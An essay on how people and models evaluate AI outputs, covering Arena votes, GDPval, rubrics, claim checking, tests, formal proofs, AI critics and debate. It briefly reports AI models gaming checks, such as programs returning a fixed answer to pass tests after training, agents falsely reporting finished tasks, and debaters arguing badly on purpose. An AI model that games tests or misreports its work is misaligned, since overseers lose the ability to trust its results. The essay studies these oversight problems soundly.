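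Seeing a good answer alongside a polished but weaker one can help readers notice what the weaker one lacks. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer found that crowd workers judged GPT-2's stories more accurately when they saw a human-written story next to them. But current models' faults, unlike GPT-2's, are not easy to see even in a side-by-side comparison.

Arena's votes can't show which effect is stronger, because nobody rated the same answers one at a time. To find out, researchers would have to vary the length or tone of answers without changing their content, then have some people rate them individually and others compare them. Song and colleagues found that annotators comparing passages side by side agreed most on the shortest ones. They suspect that comparing long texts is so demanding that length starts to influence the choice.

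### The dispute over Arena

Developers advertise their Arena scores, so they have a reason to learn what voters like. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. According to a commenter on the AI blog thezvi, Meta's announcement gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference".

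Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more formatted. When Arena tested the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The two versions may have differed in content as well as style, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of style alone. But anyone who chose the public model for its advertised score was relying on votes for a different model.

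Later that month Singh and colleagues published a broader criticism of Arena, based on about two million comparisons. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this. They found that Arena let developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

The best of several scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner was probably lucky. To show how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals and differed only by chance. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a developer can keep the lucky score and hide the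 unlucky one. Arena has since begun to publish a "rank spread" for each model, which it describes as the best and worst ranks the model could have, given the uncertainty in the scores.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper gives two different figures for the gain: about 100 points from 10 versions, and about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

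A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. A score from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good versions should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or roughly 14 points. A lead of that size corresponds to winning only 52% of comparisons. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64%, and luck alone could not produce it with that many votes, so the versions would have to differ in how much voters liked them.

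Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is good, and that new votes soon remove any advantage from luck. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. But new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes, because the new voters have much the same tastes. Picking the best-liked of 27 versions is useful if that version is also the most accurate, but a version that wins because it has the most flattering tone will keep its high score too.

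Developers can also learn from the requests people make on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far the model would have risen on Arena itself, but it is a good reason to check whether a model that does well there does equally well elsewhere.

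Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private testing, and every developer may test several versions, subject to capacity. To get a score for a model before its public release, a developer must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. This rule would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4, but a developer can still tune a model to please voters, as long as it releases that model.

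### Comparison by professionals

Arena's voters write their own requests, so they know what they wanted, but many may not know whether the answer is right. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI used a more demanding comparison in *GDPval*. They had professionals from 44 occupations create tasks from their own work, such as producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which, and decided which better fulfilled the request. These graders had the source files and wrote down their reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

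Even so, two professionals agreed only 71% of the time. The comparisons were also not fully blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons and did especially well on layout and appearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 48% of the time on presentations and 46% on PDFs but only 14% on plain text. The tasks differed as well as the formats, so these figures don't prove that graders preferred weak content because it was well laid out. Appearance is also a legitimate part of a presentation's quality. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including the formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

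Scores on GDPval have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports wins or ties on 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these figures include ties, they don't show how often a model's work was better than the human expert's. Epoch AI, which also tracks GDPval, treats the share of wins and the share of wins or ties as separate measures.

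The choice of judge also matters. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses GDPval's tasks but replaces the professionals with an LLM judge. Three such judges gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of comparisons. The professionals agreed with one another about as often, but this doesn't show how often the LLM judges would have agreed with the professionals.

### When both outputs are wrong

A Bradley-Terry ranking depends only on the differences between the models' strengths. Adding 5 to every strength leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. Ten models that all give dangerous medical advice could therefore produce the same ranking as ten that all give good advice.

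The same is true of a single comparison.

> **A:** Ramipril is safe throughout pregnancy, and there is no need to tell your doctor.
>
> **B:** Ramipril is generally considered safe in pregnancy, but do mention it at your next appointment.

B is better because it might lead the patient to someone who knows that ramipril can seriously harm a fetus. But B is still false, and a patient who followed it might keep taking the drug for weeks. An evaluator can correctly choose B without thinking that anyone should use it.

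Evaluators can report that both answers are bad if the form lets them. According to genai4a11's *Chatbot Arena*, a guide to the site, voters can choose "Both are bad" as well as a winner or a tie. But if the ranking counts that vote as a tie, two useless answers affect it the same way as two excellent ones. Researchers should report the share of such votes separately.

Comparing a model with a human expert, as GDPval does, gives a more meaningful reference point, but the expert's work may be poor too. OpenAI had other professionals re-examine a sample of GPT-5's losses to find out how serious they were. *GDPval* (2025) reports in its appendix that these professionals considered about 29% of the losing outputs bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that would be catastrophic in real use. They judged GPT-5's work better than the expert's in another 23% of cases. The remaining half or so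 were usable but not as good as the expert's.

Some of these losing outputs would therefore have been safe to use and others harmful, but they all count equally as losses. OpenAI reports no such check on the winning outputs, so we don't know how many of them were also unfit for use.

Researchers can estimate how often evaluators prefer a wrong answer to a correct one by including pairs in which they already know which answer is correct. If evaluators choose the wrong answer in 30 of 100 such pairs, a model's small lead on the other pairs may have little to do with accuracy. Pairs in which both answers are wrong are just as useful if evaluators can reject both.

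## What can be checked instead of judged by reading?

To reject two answers that are both wrong, an evaluator has to know what a right answer would be. The evaluator might find that out by asking a narrower question than "Is this summary good?" For example, if a summary says a clinic's records list 31 patients with a cough, anyone with the records can check that number, however well the summary reads.

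Narrowing the question reduces how much the writing can influence the answer, but it also leaves more out, so each method of checking misses some faults.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, written in advance, against which an evaluator scores an output. One of the largest examples is HealthBench, which tests how models respond in conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, the organisers of HealthBench gathered 5,000 conversations and filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency. Then 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote separate criteria for each conversation. The 48,562 different criteria, nearly ten per conversation, cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the model followed instructions. An LLM judge uses them to score the models' responses.

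Here is an invented rubric for a user who is ten weeks pregnant and asks whether she can keep taking ramipril.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ramipril can harm a fetus | 10 | Yes | No |
| Tells her to contact a doctor promptly | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests bringing recent blood pressure readings | 4 | No | Yes |
| Explains why blood pressure matters in pregnancy | 3 | No | Yes |
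| Uses plain language | 3 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **28** | **18 (64%)** | **18 (64%)** |

An evaluator asked only for an overall rating might well have preferred B, which is clearer and more thorough. With the rubric, evaluators can see that B lacks the warning, and two who disagree about B can see which criterion they disagree about. But adding up the scores hides the problem again, because B's points for three smaller merits make up for the missing warning.

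One solution is to make some criteria compulsory. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test by Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. Upwork took 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to their clients' satisfaction, and expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each. They labelled each criterion critical, important, optional or a pitfall, and a job counted as complete only if it met all the critical ones. If the warning about ramipril were labelled critical, B would fail.

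A criterion that one physician writes may reflect only that physician's views. HealthBench therefore includes a subset of 3,671 conversations with standard criteria that several physicians validated. These 34 criteria cover critical behaviour, such as sending someone to emergency care. They have to be general enough to fit many conversations, so they can't mention every dangerous drug. Applying them also takes judgement, and the physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's study often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

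A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. A third reply could meet all five criteria above and also tell the user to double her dose until the appointment. It would still score 100%, because no criterion covers that advice. Pitfall criteria help catch common mistakes but not unexpected ones. An expert who reads the whole reply might notice the advice at once, like the doctor who was horrified by an output that was readable and accurate. So after evaluators score the criteria, it is worth asking them whether anything else would stop them from using the output.

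Average scores can also hide rare failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. The models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Those models are now old, but the difference between average and worst-case performance matters for any model.

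Reiter gives the example of a model that writes excellent texts 99% of the time and inaccurate, unsafe or otherwise poor ones 1% of the time. If the good texts score 100 and the bad ones 0, the average is 99. Someone who checks 100 randomly chosen outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones, since 0.99^100 = 0.37. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to check 299. Testers can search for failures on purpose, but Reiter points out that models fail in unpredictable contexts, so testers can't guarantee that they will find them all.

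### Checking claims one by one

Someone reading a page full of facts can easily miss a false one, especially if it sits between true ones. Claim checking takes the facts out of the prose. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, describe a version that a language model carries out, based on an earlier method called SAFE:

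1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It relaxes the blood vessels" becomes "Ramipril relaxes the blood vessels".
3. Search the web for each claim and decide whether the results support it.

SAFE also removes claims irrelevant to the request. Findeis and colleagues left that step out because they wanted to know whether everything in the text was true.

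The following invented answer contains ten claims.

> Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor that relaxes the blood vessels. Doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure and heart failure. Patients take it by mouth, and it can cause dizziness and a dry cough. It came into medical use in 1989. It can seriously harm a fetus, so doctors advise against taking it during pregnancy.

| Claims about ramipril | Result | Number |
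|---|---|---|
| Is an ACE inhibitor; treats high blood pressure; treats heart failure; relaxes the blood vessels; is taken by mouth; can cause dizziness; can cause a dry cough; came into use in 1989 | Supported | 8 |
| Most patients prefer it to older drugs | No evidence found | 1 |
| Is safe throughout pregnancy | Contradicted | 1 |

The supported share is 8/10 = 80%. Someone improving the answer can see which two sentences to change, which they could not learn from a rating of 4 out of 5.

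The share of supported claims is a poor measure of how safe the answer is. Deleting the dangerous claim about pregnancy would raise it to 8/9, or 89%, but so would deleting the harmless claim about what patients prefer. Adding ten more true facts, such as the drug's chemical formula, would raise it to 18/20, or 90%, with the dangerous claim still there. An answer that said only "Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor" would score 100%. The share also doesn't reflect what an answer leaves out, so an evaluator needs a list of what the answer should contain, which a rubric can provide.

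To find out whether claim checking helps, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each request and then put errors into one of them, so they knew which answer was better. Three non-expert annotators compared each pair. They called 18% of the comparisons a tie and chose the better answer in 76.83% of the rest, or about 63% of all comparisons.

Findeis and colleagues gave the same pairs to LLM judges. GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time when they simply asked it which text was better, and 81% of the time when they also gave it the results of the claim checks. With more detailed instructions, which included writing its own answer first, it reached 78% without the checks and 80% with them. So most of the improvement did not require looking anything up. The researchers had also added the errors to the text themselves, and a model's own errors may be harder to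 find.

Checking claims by web search depends on the quality of the search results. In Findeis and colleagues' system, a language model decides whether a page supports a claim, but nothing checks whether the page is right. The system may therefore accept a popular myth and reject a true but obscure fact. A web search also can't show how many of a clinic's patients reported a cough, because the records aren't online.

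A reference needs at least two checks, one that the cited work exists and one that it supports the sentence citing it. A program can do much of the first by looking up the title and authors in a catalogue, but the second requires someone to read the work. The sources Gemini cited for a summit that never took place would have passed only the first check. Ding and colleagues found that few readers do even that one.

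### Running a program

People can check whether a program works by running it. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the correct one. For example, if a model writes a program that divides a restaurant bill, a test can check that three people who share a bill of €90 pay €30 each. The program passes only if it returns 30, however neat its comments are.

A test covers only the cases its author chose. A program that splits bills might pass its tests but round each person's share of a €100 bill for three to €33.33, leaving the restaurant a cent short. If the tests all expect 30, a program could also pass by returning 30 every time. Training can encourage this. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests.

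A program can pass thorough tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. It may duplicate a function that already exists in the project, use names that nobody else will understand, or solve the problem in a way that makes the next change much harder. These faults don't affect the program's current results, so tests that check only results can't detect them. Maintainers still have to read the code, but tests let them spend that time on design instead of checking results.

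A second measurement can sometimes show part of what the first one misses. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) describes KernelBench-Mega, a contest in which models write fast programs for graphics processors. Claude Fable 5's program ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised baseline, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8's at 14.4 times and GPT-5.5's at 4.34 times. The contest is named after the "megakernel", a single program that does all the work at once. Running times don't show whether an entry is a megakernel. A profiling tool, which records what the processor does, showed that Fable's entry started one program for each word fragment it produced, while the other high-scoring entries started between 4 and 14. According to one of the contest's maintainers, Fable's was the first genuine megakernel submitted.

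The same approach works for tasks that involve more than code. Clark also describes OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks involve programs such as Slack and Zotero, as well as imitation websites for things like insurance claims. The evaluators score the state the agent leaves the computer in, so an agent that convincingly reports filing a claim still fails if the claim isn't on the website.

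The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and averaged 54.8% with partial credit. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but someone who needs an insurance claim filed would want to know the rate of full completion.

A check of the final state can miss damage in places it doesn't cover. If an agent files a claim correctly but deletes a folder along the way, the agent will pass unless someone thought to check that the folder was still there.

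### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be fluent and wrong, and a long one may take experts months to read. If a person or model writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean can check that every step follows from the ones before it. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from its assumptions, and the reader doesn't need to understand the argument or trust whoever wrote it.

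But a person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what it should. Suppose that a shop wants a proof that its software never sells more items than it has in stock. A model writes this theorem, with a one-line proof, and Lean accepts it:

`theorem never_oversells (stock order : Nat) : stock - order ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _`

The theorem is true of any two natural numbers, whatever the software does, even though it looks like a guarantee that the stock left after an order is never below zero. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers, which have no negative values, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. A customer could order five items when the shop has three, and the theorem would still hold. The shop needed a proof that the software accepts an order only if `order ≤ stock`.

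A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, a theorem about every natural number smaller than zero is true whatever it concludes, because no such number exists.

Formal proof greatly reduces how much people have to read. They still have to understand the statement and the definitions it uses, but they don't have to read the proof, which might run to thousands of lines. They can test their understanding on a case that the theorem ought to rule out. Here, trying a stock of 3 and an order of 5 would have exposed the problem.

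Like a confident tone in ordinary prose, the name `never_oversells` can lead readers to assume what the theorem proves. Readers should disregard the name because it has no effect on what Lean checks.

### Carrying out research ideas

No test or proof can settle whether a research idea is good. Experts usually judge such ideas by reading a proposal, before anyone has results. Two Stanford studies show that these judgements can be far from how the projects turn out.

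For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers in language technology each wrote a project proposal, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, then ranked the 5% or so that remained after near-duplicates were removed to find the best. 79 experts, some of whom had also written proposals, reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from, spending about half an hour on each review.

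The reviewers gave the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The differences in feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality were not significant. The AI's proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902, which could have helped their scores.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 other researchers carry out some of these ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. Each researcher got a random idea from their preferred topics and wasn't told whether a person or the AI had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper on it. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing whose idea each one was.

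| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI's ideas started ahead of the human ideas on every measure and ended up behind on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it was not statistically significant across the 43 projects. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the lead was significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

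In most cases, the scores for the proposals were only weakly related to the scores for the resulting papers. For the AI's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so proposals rated more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores as papers.

Si and colleagues looked for reasons in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the result was hard to predict, but that the project would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual measures of success and heavy computing requirements, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

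In one case, the AI proposed testing a method with native speakers of several languages and experts on their cultures. A reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the people with an LLM judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for having no human evaluation. The first reviewer had given the proposal credit for an evaluation that nobody was likely to do. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the AI's ideas and for none of the ideas written by people, but leaving those six out didn't change the overall result.

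Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. The people who worked on the AI's ideas spent less time, 94 hours against 113, but reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for following the original idea and for code quality. Luck may explain some of the fall. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all 49 of the system's top-ranked ideas. If that extra half point came from unusually generous reviewers, a new group would not repeat it, but more than a point of the fall would still be unexplained.

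The ideas were all about ways of instructing language models. The AI that wrote them is more than two years old, so current models may well have better ideas. The result about the reviewers is more likely to last, because they were experts in the field, read carefully, and still gave the highest scores to the ideas that later did worst. The later reviewers also judged by reading, but they could see results.

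To get those results, Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per idea before computing costs. Each proposal had two to four reviews, which cost $25 each. Researchers can't carry out every idea, but they could carry out a random sample to learn how well the cheaper reviews predict results.

### Applying an employer's standard

Epoch AI tests models on its own tasks and judges the results as an employer would, by deciding whether to use them. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (summarised by Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models met 65% of the criteria, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

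A model can therefore score fairly high without producing any usable work. One reason is that some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's house style, the model included too much information, while Epoch's own designer drew a clean, simple chart.

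Epoch had also dropped the task of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping such tasks leaves only what models can't yet do in the average, so it understates how much of Epoch's work they can do.

The next round, in November, shows why it can be worth grading such work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. But on Epoch's own hand-graded tasks, Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

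In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The last fault is very hard to see in a finished report, and checking the claims wouldn't reveal it, because every finding may be true and clearly explained. Only someone who knows the data can tell that the most important finding is missing or appears too late in the report. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, but not that of an Epoch employee.

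These results come from one organisation's work, reflect its own idea of quality, and rest on few tasks. If the November round was about as large as the October one, a 17-point gap equals the full marks for about two tasks, so very different results on a handful of tasks could produce it. The index covers far more questions, and the two methods may measure different abilities.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, applies a similar standard to freelance work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. Evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

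In one of Clark's examples, a client wants a 3D model and realistic images of their engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, the client wants an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, about 60 seconds long and set to an existing voice recording. In a third, the client wants images of a redesigned bathroom and a floor plan based on a scanned drawing, photographs and measurements.

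| Date | Model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, but The Decoder and Clark give 16.1% for Fable 5. The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The Center for AI Safety had improved the software around the models by July, which may explain part of the increase since launch.

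GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index but won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. The question was almost the same in both, but the Remote Labor Index includes much more video, audio and 3D design. The claim that a model is "as good as a professional" therefore means little without a list of the tasks.

The automation rate also gives small and large jobs equal weight. Scale AI reports that Manus earned $1,720 at launch, or 1.2% of the projects' total value. That is about half the share of projects it completed successfully, so its successes were mostly on cheaper projects.

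Scale AI also examined hundreds of the failures at launch. In 35.7% of them, the work was incomplete or malformed, with videos that stopped early, missing files or empty folders. Anyone can find these faults by opening the folder, and a program could too. In 45.6% of failures, the quality was below what a client would accept from a professional. To judge that, an evaluator has to look at the ring or watch the advertisement, and know what good work in that field looks like.

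## Can AI models help readers find the faults they miss?

Someone reading a long program may overlook the one line that lets a stranger open private files, but can often confirm the problem within a minute if a colleague points to the line and explains it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models could take over the harder job of finding faults, leaving people to confirm them.

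Some faults are easier to confirm than others. Anyone with a clinic's records can check a model's comment that a summary of those records gives the wrong number of coughs. A comment that the summary leaves out the most important finding may be just as correct, but it could be made about almost any summary, and only someone who knows the data well can confirm it.

### Critics that list faults

A critic is a model that comments on another model's output. Saunders and colleagues used one as follows:

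1. An evaluator receives a passage, a question about it and a short summary that answers the question.
2. The critic writes eight comments on the summary, and the model sorts them by how helpful it expects them to be.
3. The evaluator checks the comments against the passage, keeps or edits the good ones, and adds any other faults.
4. The evaluator rates the summary from 1 to 7.

Other evaluators, who did the same task without the critic, found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries and gave them an average score of 5.6. Evaluators with the critic found fault with 78% and gave an average score of 4.9.

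To test whether the critic also improved the quality of criticism, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Evaluators found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critic. The writers of these summaries considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so evaluators didn't seem to be accepting whatever the critic wrote. But even with help and no time limit, they missed more than half of the intended flaws.

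An empty list of faults is also weak evidence that a text is sound. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could tell that some summaries were flawed without being able to name the flaw. Larger models did not clearly close this gap.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer programs. They trained it with RLHF, which could have taught it to write convincing complaints about bugs that did not exist. To make this less likely, they had contractors hide bugs in ChatGPT's programs and describe them before rating the critiques. The contractors therefore knew of at least one real bug and could check whether a critique had caught it.

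CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the contractors who wrote critiques for comparison. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they would probably miss a bug that CriticGPT had missed.

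The critic was a version of GPT-4 and was given only short pieces of code, so these results are weak evidence of how many bugs current models can find. The trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms applies to any critic.

Suppose that 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and that a critic finds 15 of those bugs but also reports nonexistent bugs in 20 of the 80 sound programs. A reader who can run the programs might confirm 14 of the real bugs and believe 2 of the false reports, and so reject 16 programs, 14 of them correctly. A reader who can't check the reports and believes them all adopts the critic's verdicts, rejecting 35 programs, 20 of which are sound.

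McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The comparison shows that a critic can direct attention to answers worth reviewing again, although about three quarters of its warnings didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. It doesn't show how much the critiques helped people see faults, because the critic also chose which answers they reviewed.

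### Debate

A model that points out faults can itself be wrong, but another model can check its criticisms. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models debate while a person judges. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with difficult questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters had the story but the judges did not, which imitated a person supervising a model that knows more. A debate went like this:

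1. The judge receives a question with one right answer and one wrong one. Each debater has to defend one of them.
2. Both debaters write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They can quote the story, and a program marks whether each quotation is genuine.
3. They read each other's arguments and reply, for three rounds in total.
4. The judge reads the whole debate and chooses an answer.

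As a comparison, some judges dealt with a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered 89% of such hard questions correctly. The human judges of the debates did nearly as well without seeing the stories, and letting them question the debaters made no difference. The judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

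Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made model judges more accurate when two equally persuasive models argued opposite sides, but less accurate when a single model advised them.

The conditions were favourable for debate. The 21 human judges had passed a selection test and practised for weeks, and they could rely on verified quotations. Without these, Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Earlier, two studies from 2022 had found that debates of one or two turns did not help people with hard reading questions, and a 2023 study had found a benefit with human debaters but not with models.

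### Debates about real-world claims

Most arguments are not about a short story that a program can search. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the single adviser, with reference sources to cite.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The small fall is the net result of two large effects, which appear when the adviser's sessions are split by whether it argued for the truth.

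| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

With a single adviser, the result depended mostly on whether the adviser was right. When the adviser argued against people who had started with the correct answer, about half of them gave it up.

The adviser was wrong in about half of the sessions, much more often than one would expect from a good model. By these figures, people would do better with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time. They would still accept most of the adviser's errors, though, so debate is more useful to someone whose job is to catch errors.

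*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, in which 507 people judged questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides from its own knowledge, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants' accuracy rose significantly with a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

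The size of the gain is a little misleading because people in the debate condition started out worse than guessing, so a debate that only made them unsure would have moved them towards 50%. Their final 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing in a group of about 92 people, the size the percentages imply. There is better evidence from a larger pool, which included people who later discussed the debate in groups. In that pool, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were correct, rising to 75% among the most confident quarter or so.

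This is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. One likely reason is that these judges had no verified quotations, though the questions and judges also differed. Carro and colleagues also cite research in which debate did not consistently beat answering directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

Models that judged the same debates got mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

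Debate may also work less well as the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), researchers compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given difference in ability, debate succeeded most often, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that simple debate also assumes the debaters will really oppose each other. If they share a mistaken belief, or one of them argues badly on purpose, the judge may never hear the best objection.

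### Models that replace the reader

An LLM judge evaluates outputs itself, which costs less than having a person evaluate them with a model's help. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested how well such judges find bad summaries among mostly good ones. They used news summaries that both crowd workers and three developers of summarisation systems had scored from 1 to 5. They treated the developers' scores as ground truth and counted a score of 3 or less as poor.

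| Fault | Poor summaries found: crowd / GPT-4 | Warnings that were right: crowd / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly organised | 22% / 48% | 46% / 79% |
| Doesn't match the article | 17% / 71% | 8% / 65% |
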